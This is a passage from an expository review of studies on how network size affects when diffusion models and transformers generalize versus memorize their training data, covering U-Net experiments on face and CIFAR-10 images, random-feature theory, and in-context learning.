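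The added noise probably also delays memorization. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, a diffusion transformer began to reproduce its 4,096 training patterns after about 460,000 steps, according to a fitted law. A GPT-type model with a matching architecture did so after only about 7,000. The researchers suggest that the constantly changing noise acts like extra training data.

Generalization doesn't always come first. The patterns in that experiment had 36 black or white squares, divided into groups that each had to contain an even number of black ones. A diffusion model with 16.5 million parameters learned this rule in about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Its memorization time hardly depended on group size. For groups of six, the model learned the rule from about 4,000 patterns but not from 1,000 or 2,000, because it memorized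 those smaller sets first. No model learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The order therefore depends on how hard the rule is and how much data there is to memorize, as in modular arithmetic.

### Three widths on photographs of faces

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured both times on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They trained on 128 to 32,768 photographs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to grayscale. Their networks were U-Nets, which process an image at several resolutions. The base width W, the number of channels at the finest resolution, was 16, 32 or 64, giving about 1, 4 or 16 million parameters.

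At 40 points during training, each network generated 10,000 images. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the images' quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, here 10,000 held-out faces. A lower FID means better quality. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as its second nearest.

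Generalization time (T_gen) here is the number of training steps until FID levels off at its minimum, and memorization time (T_mem) is the number until copies of training images begin to appear. Both come from the same run on real images, whereas Song and Ye measured memorization time on random labels.

At W = 32, FID reached its minimum after roughly 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies of training images began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, so memorization time grew in proportion to the size of the training set. One network trained on 1,024 faces had produced no copies by step 190,000, but by step 1.62 million, 47% of its output was copies.

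Wider networks reached both points sooner. T_gen was proportional to 1/W and T_mem to n/W. With the reported constants, this gives

T_gen ≈ 3,000,000 / W

T_mem ≈ 9,600 × n / W

where 9,600 is 300 steps per image multiplied by the width of 32. For 1,024 faces, the two laws predict:

| Width | Parameters | T_gen (steps) | T_mem (steps) | T_mem ÷ T_gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 188,000 | 614,000 | 3.3 |
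| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 307,000 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 154,000 | 3.3 |

Doubling the width halves both the generalization time and the memorization time, so memorization still takes 3.3 times as long as generalization. This ratio equals 0.0032 × n, where n is the number of face images. Ten times as many images would raise it to 33. With about 310 images, the two times would be equal at every width, so which comes first in these networks depends on the amount of data and not on their size.

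The interval between generalization and memorization still shrinks, from about 426,000 steps at width 16 to 107,000 at width 64. A developer who doubles the width but keeps the same stopping time could end up with copies that the narrower network would not have produced. Doubling the width also roughly doubles the computation needed to generalize, because each step takes about four times as much work and the network needs about half as many steps.

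Three widths are too few to establish a power law, and Bonnaire and colleagues note that finding the full dependence on parameter count would require testing many more sizes.

### Fast and slow directions

To explain why the two times separate, Bonnaire and colleagues analyzed a simplified model called a random-feature network, which has one hidden layer of p units. The weights into that layer keep their random starting values, and training changes only the weights out of it. Because its features never change, the network is an extreme case of lazy training. Its training data are n lists of d random numbers.

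Training this network splits into independent directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, a number that measures how strongly the hidden units respond along it. The error in that direction decays exponentially, over a time proportional to

(p/d) / λ

so directions with large eigenvalues are learned fast. When p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, the eigenvalues that matter form two groups:

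| | Large eigenvalues | Small eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| How many | About d | About n |
| Typical size | Proportional to p/d | Proportional to p/n |
| Learning time | Constant | Proportional to n/d |
| Effect of learning them | Error falls on training and new data | Error falls on training data and rises on new data |

The remaining directions affect neither error. The large eigenvalues account for generalization and the small ones for memorization. Adding training examples makes the small eigenvalues smaller, which delays memorization but doesn't change the generalization time, as in the U-Nets.

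Adding units has little effect on either time. A larger p increases both groups of eigenvalues, but it also increases the factor p/d in the learning time, and the two changes cancel. The cancellation is incomplete for memorization when the network is close to full. At low noise, the theory's formula for the edge of the small group gives approximately

T_mem ∝ (n/d) / (1 − √(n/p))²

Compared with an infinitely wide network, memorization takes 4 times as long with 4 hidden units per training example, 1.8 times as long with 16, and 1.3 times as long with 64. Extra width therefore speeds up memorization considerably in a network near its capacity but hardly at all in one with plenty of spare capacity.

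For very wide networks, the theory matches the U-Net result that size does not change the ratio of the two times, but it doesn't reproduce the drop in both times as W grows. This may be because the theory divides the network's output by √p. Without that factor, the same learning rate would change the output p times as fast, and both times would fall as 1/p. Bonnaire and colleagues report no such scaling for their U-Nets, and they used a learning rate of 0.01 at every width. Extra width may therefore have raised the effective learning rate, as it may have in the modular arithmetic studies, and sped up all learning by the same factor.

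Another of their experiments only partly fits this explanation. They trained simpler networks, with widths of 64, 128 and 256, on lists of eight numbers drawn from two overlapping clusters. Memorization time again fell in proportion to 1/W, but the effect of width on generalization time was inconclusive. If width had acted only as a higher learning rate, generalization time should have fallen too.

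The theory also greatly simplifies the task. Its data follow a single bell curve, so the score the network has to learn is a linear function of the input. Natural images require a network to learn edges, textures and shapes, and a network with frozen features might not learn them in the same order or at the same relative speeds.

### When a network cannot memorize at all

Both laws assume that the network is large enough to memorize its training set. If the training set exceeds a threshold size n*, which depends on the network, the network can't represent the jagged score that leads to individual training images, however long it trains. In the random-feature theory, this happens when there are more training examples than hidden units. Some overfitting remains above the threshold, but the network no longer reproduces its training data.

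Size affects this threshold because a larger network can store more images. Enlarging a network that would never copy its training set can therefore make it copy after long enough training. Early stopping can still prevent this if T_gen comes before T_mem.

Bonnaire and colleagues did not locate the threshold for their U-Nets. They found the smallest training set that produced no copies at each of three training times, T_gen, 3 T_gen and 8 T_gen. The required number of images rose each time, and they expect it to approach n* as training time grows. In their longest run, on 32,768 faces, training and test error remained close together after 11 million steps. According to the memorization law, the first copies should appear at about 9.8 million steps for that many faces, so the run ended too early to show whether the network had reached its limit or needed more time.

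### Half a billion parameters and 16,384 images

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) tested the common view that diffusion models generalize because they are too small to memorize. It used a U-Net with about 500 million parameters and up to 16,384 small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which gave the model about ten parameters for every color value in the largest training set.

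With all 16,384 photographs, the model reached its best FID, 5.4, at about the time training and validation error began to diverge, and none of the images it generated then were copies. After 262,144 steps, about 1% were copies, compared with 100% for the smaller training sets. Memorization time again grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. A law fitted to sets of up to 2,048 images predicted the memorization time for 16,384 to within 12%.

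In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Given the same starting noise, the networks produced nearly identical images until memorization began, and then their outputs diverged. Because the networks shared no training images, the early agreement is good evidence that both had learned the general structure of faces. A 165-million-parameter text model likewise improved on unseen text before it began to reproduce its training passages.

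Their explanation for the law applies to a broad class of lazy networks. Each training image supplies only 1/n of the training signal, so the part of the score that leads to that particular image develops at a rate proportional to 1/n. All the images contribute to their shared structure, so its rate doesn't depend on n. Favero and colleagues derive a lower limit on memorization time of

T_mem ≳ n / σ^ν

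where σ is the noise level and ν depends on the type of network. The limit contains no term for network size, which is in line with the random-feature theory for very wide networks.

Favero and colleagues show that very large networks can generalize before they memorize. They did not vary a network's size while keeping its data fixed, so neither their theory nor their experiments show how size affects when each happens. The gap between the two might be longer or shorter in a smaller network.

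Their experiments with an artificial grammar also show that generalization can be incomplete when memorization begins. The grammar builds strings through several levels of rules, and learning the deeper levels takes more examples. In one case, the network needed about 10,000 strings to learn all five levels but had only 1,024. It learned the lower levels during training, but it produced strings that obeyed the two deepest levels only once it was copying its training data. A single generalization time may not reflect this partial progress, and increasing network size might speed up learning at some levels more than at others.

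### Do larger networks need fewer repeats or fewer steps?

Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed memorization even when each image came up equally often. They trained networks on 128 to 512 faces, using every image at every step, and memorization time still grew in proportion to the number of faces. Favero and colleagues likewise found that memorization took about the same number of steps with small batches as with the full training set.

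In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) found instead that, with batches of 16 to 128 images, the number of steps before memorization was inversely proportional to batch size, so memorization depended on how many times the network saw each image. They used the Adam optimizer and small batches, while Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum, but no one has shown that either difference explains the disagreement. Until researchers resolve it, comparisons of network sizes have to keep the batch size fixed.

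### Wider ranges of size

Marion and Wu also trained five sizes of U-Net on CIFAR-10, from 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger networks began to memorize sooner, measured by when their error on test images started to diverge from their training error. They also produced better images before that point, so increasing size did not lower the best quality a network could reach by stopping training early.

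This agrees with the direction of the 1/W law for memorization but doesn't test whether both times shrink equally. Marion and Wu did not fit a law for size, and their results make generalization time hard to define. In a typical run, image quality improved, worsened and then improved again. Quality scores were also nearly the same whether generated images were compared with training or test images, even after the network had started copying.

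Marion and Wu argue that the linear growth of T_mem with n largely explains why diffusion models in practice rarely copy their training data, because developers stop training long before memorization begins. But their size comparison implies that enlarging a model while keeping the dataset and number of steps the same narrows that margin.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* provides better evidence on when models generalize and when they memorize. It compares diffusion transformers with 2.2 million, 16.5 million and 129.5 million parameters on patterns of black and white squares. Each larger model both learned the rule and memorized sooner, and the smallest hardly memorized within a million steps. The researchers conclude that a larger model does not necessarily generalize for longer, but they do not estimate how strongly each time depends on size. The models also differed in both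 width and depth.

The criterion for generalization in that experiment is fairly undemanding. A group of six squares has only 32 valid arrangements, and 4,096 training patterns contain 24,576 groups, so the models had almost certainly seen every arrangement many times. They could produce a new valid pattern by recombining groups they had memorized. The measured generalization time may therefore include some time spent memorizing groups.

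*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses the same kind of artificial grammar as Favero and colleagues and reports that the period of generalization before memorization became shorter as models grew, up to a certain capacity. This is consistent with the finding that both times shrink by the same factor, because the interval between them then shrinks too, as it does in the table for 1,024 faces. Only a change in the ratio of the two times would count against that finding. The capacity limit on the effect resembles the random-feature formula, in which extra width speeds up memorization only until the network has ample capacity.

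### Why might the speedups be equal here and unequal in modular arithmetic?

In the example at prime 113, Song and Ye's fitted laws predict that roughly doubling the parameter count makes memorization 7 to 17 times faster but generalization only about twice as fast. On faces, quadrupling the parameter count halved the time each took.

Part of the difference may come from how much of their storage capacity the networks used. The transformer in this example goes from using 38% to using 20%, a range in which extra capacity greatly speeds up memorization. The U-Nets may have had more capacity to spare. The amount is hard to calculate because a generated face can count as a copy without matching the original pixel for pixel, so it takes fewer bits to store than an exact image.

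Spare capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because neither Song and Ye's laws nor the random-feature theory predicts that extra parameters should halve both the memorization time and the generalization time. For a network with almost all its capacity unused, Song and Ye's laws predict that extra parameters speed up generalization more than memorization, while the random-feature theory predicts that neither time changes much.

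The optimizer is another possible explanation, since Song and Ye used AdamW while Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum. If width mainly increased the U-Nets' effective learning rate, we would expect an equal speedup, and we would learn little from it about how capacity affects the race.

The tasks also differ in whether memorization can reuse what the network learned by generalizing. A network has to store each random label from scratch, but one that is learning to copy a particular face can use what it has already learned about faces in general. Anything that helps it learn this shared structure sooner could also help it copy sooner, so the times at which it generalizes and memorizes would change together.

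### Wider transformers kept in-context learning for longer

In-context learning can also come first and then give way to memorization, as in the handwritten-character experiments described earlier. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a similar task, with eight labeled images in the input instead of two. To test whether a network was copying labels from the input, they assigned new labels at random, so recalling labels from the weights would not help.

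In a 12-layer network of width 64, accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while training error kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so it missed the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

Depth had no consistent effect. An 18-layer network reached a lower peak accuracy than a 12-layer one, and accuracy declined at about the same rate at every depth. Wider networks reached higher peaks, and their accuracy declined more slowly.

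This is surprising because width seemed to help memorization more. Singh and colleagues found that wider networks consistently did better on data that required recall, but width gave no consistent benefit on data that required copying. They suggest that the two strategies compete for space in the values each layer passes to the next, and that a wider network has room for both. They did not measure this competition directly, and they ran only two seeds per setting.

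The weight decay results give some indirect support. Weight decay could stop the decline, and applying it to the feed-forward layers or the image-processing layers helped, but applying it to the attention layers alone did not. Feed-forward layers are a likely place for memorized labels, so penalizing them may have held memorization back. The decline also occurred without weight decay, so it did not depend on the mechanism in Nguyen and Reddy's kinetic model, in which weight decay on attention lets memorization catch up.

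Wurgaft and colleagues found the opposite effect of width, but they widened only the feed-forward layers, which adds room for memorized answers. Singh and colleagues widened the channel that carries information between layers, and both strategies use that channel. Adding the same number of parameters could therefore shorten or lengthen the period of generalization, depending on which part of the transformer they are added to.
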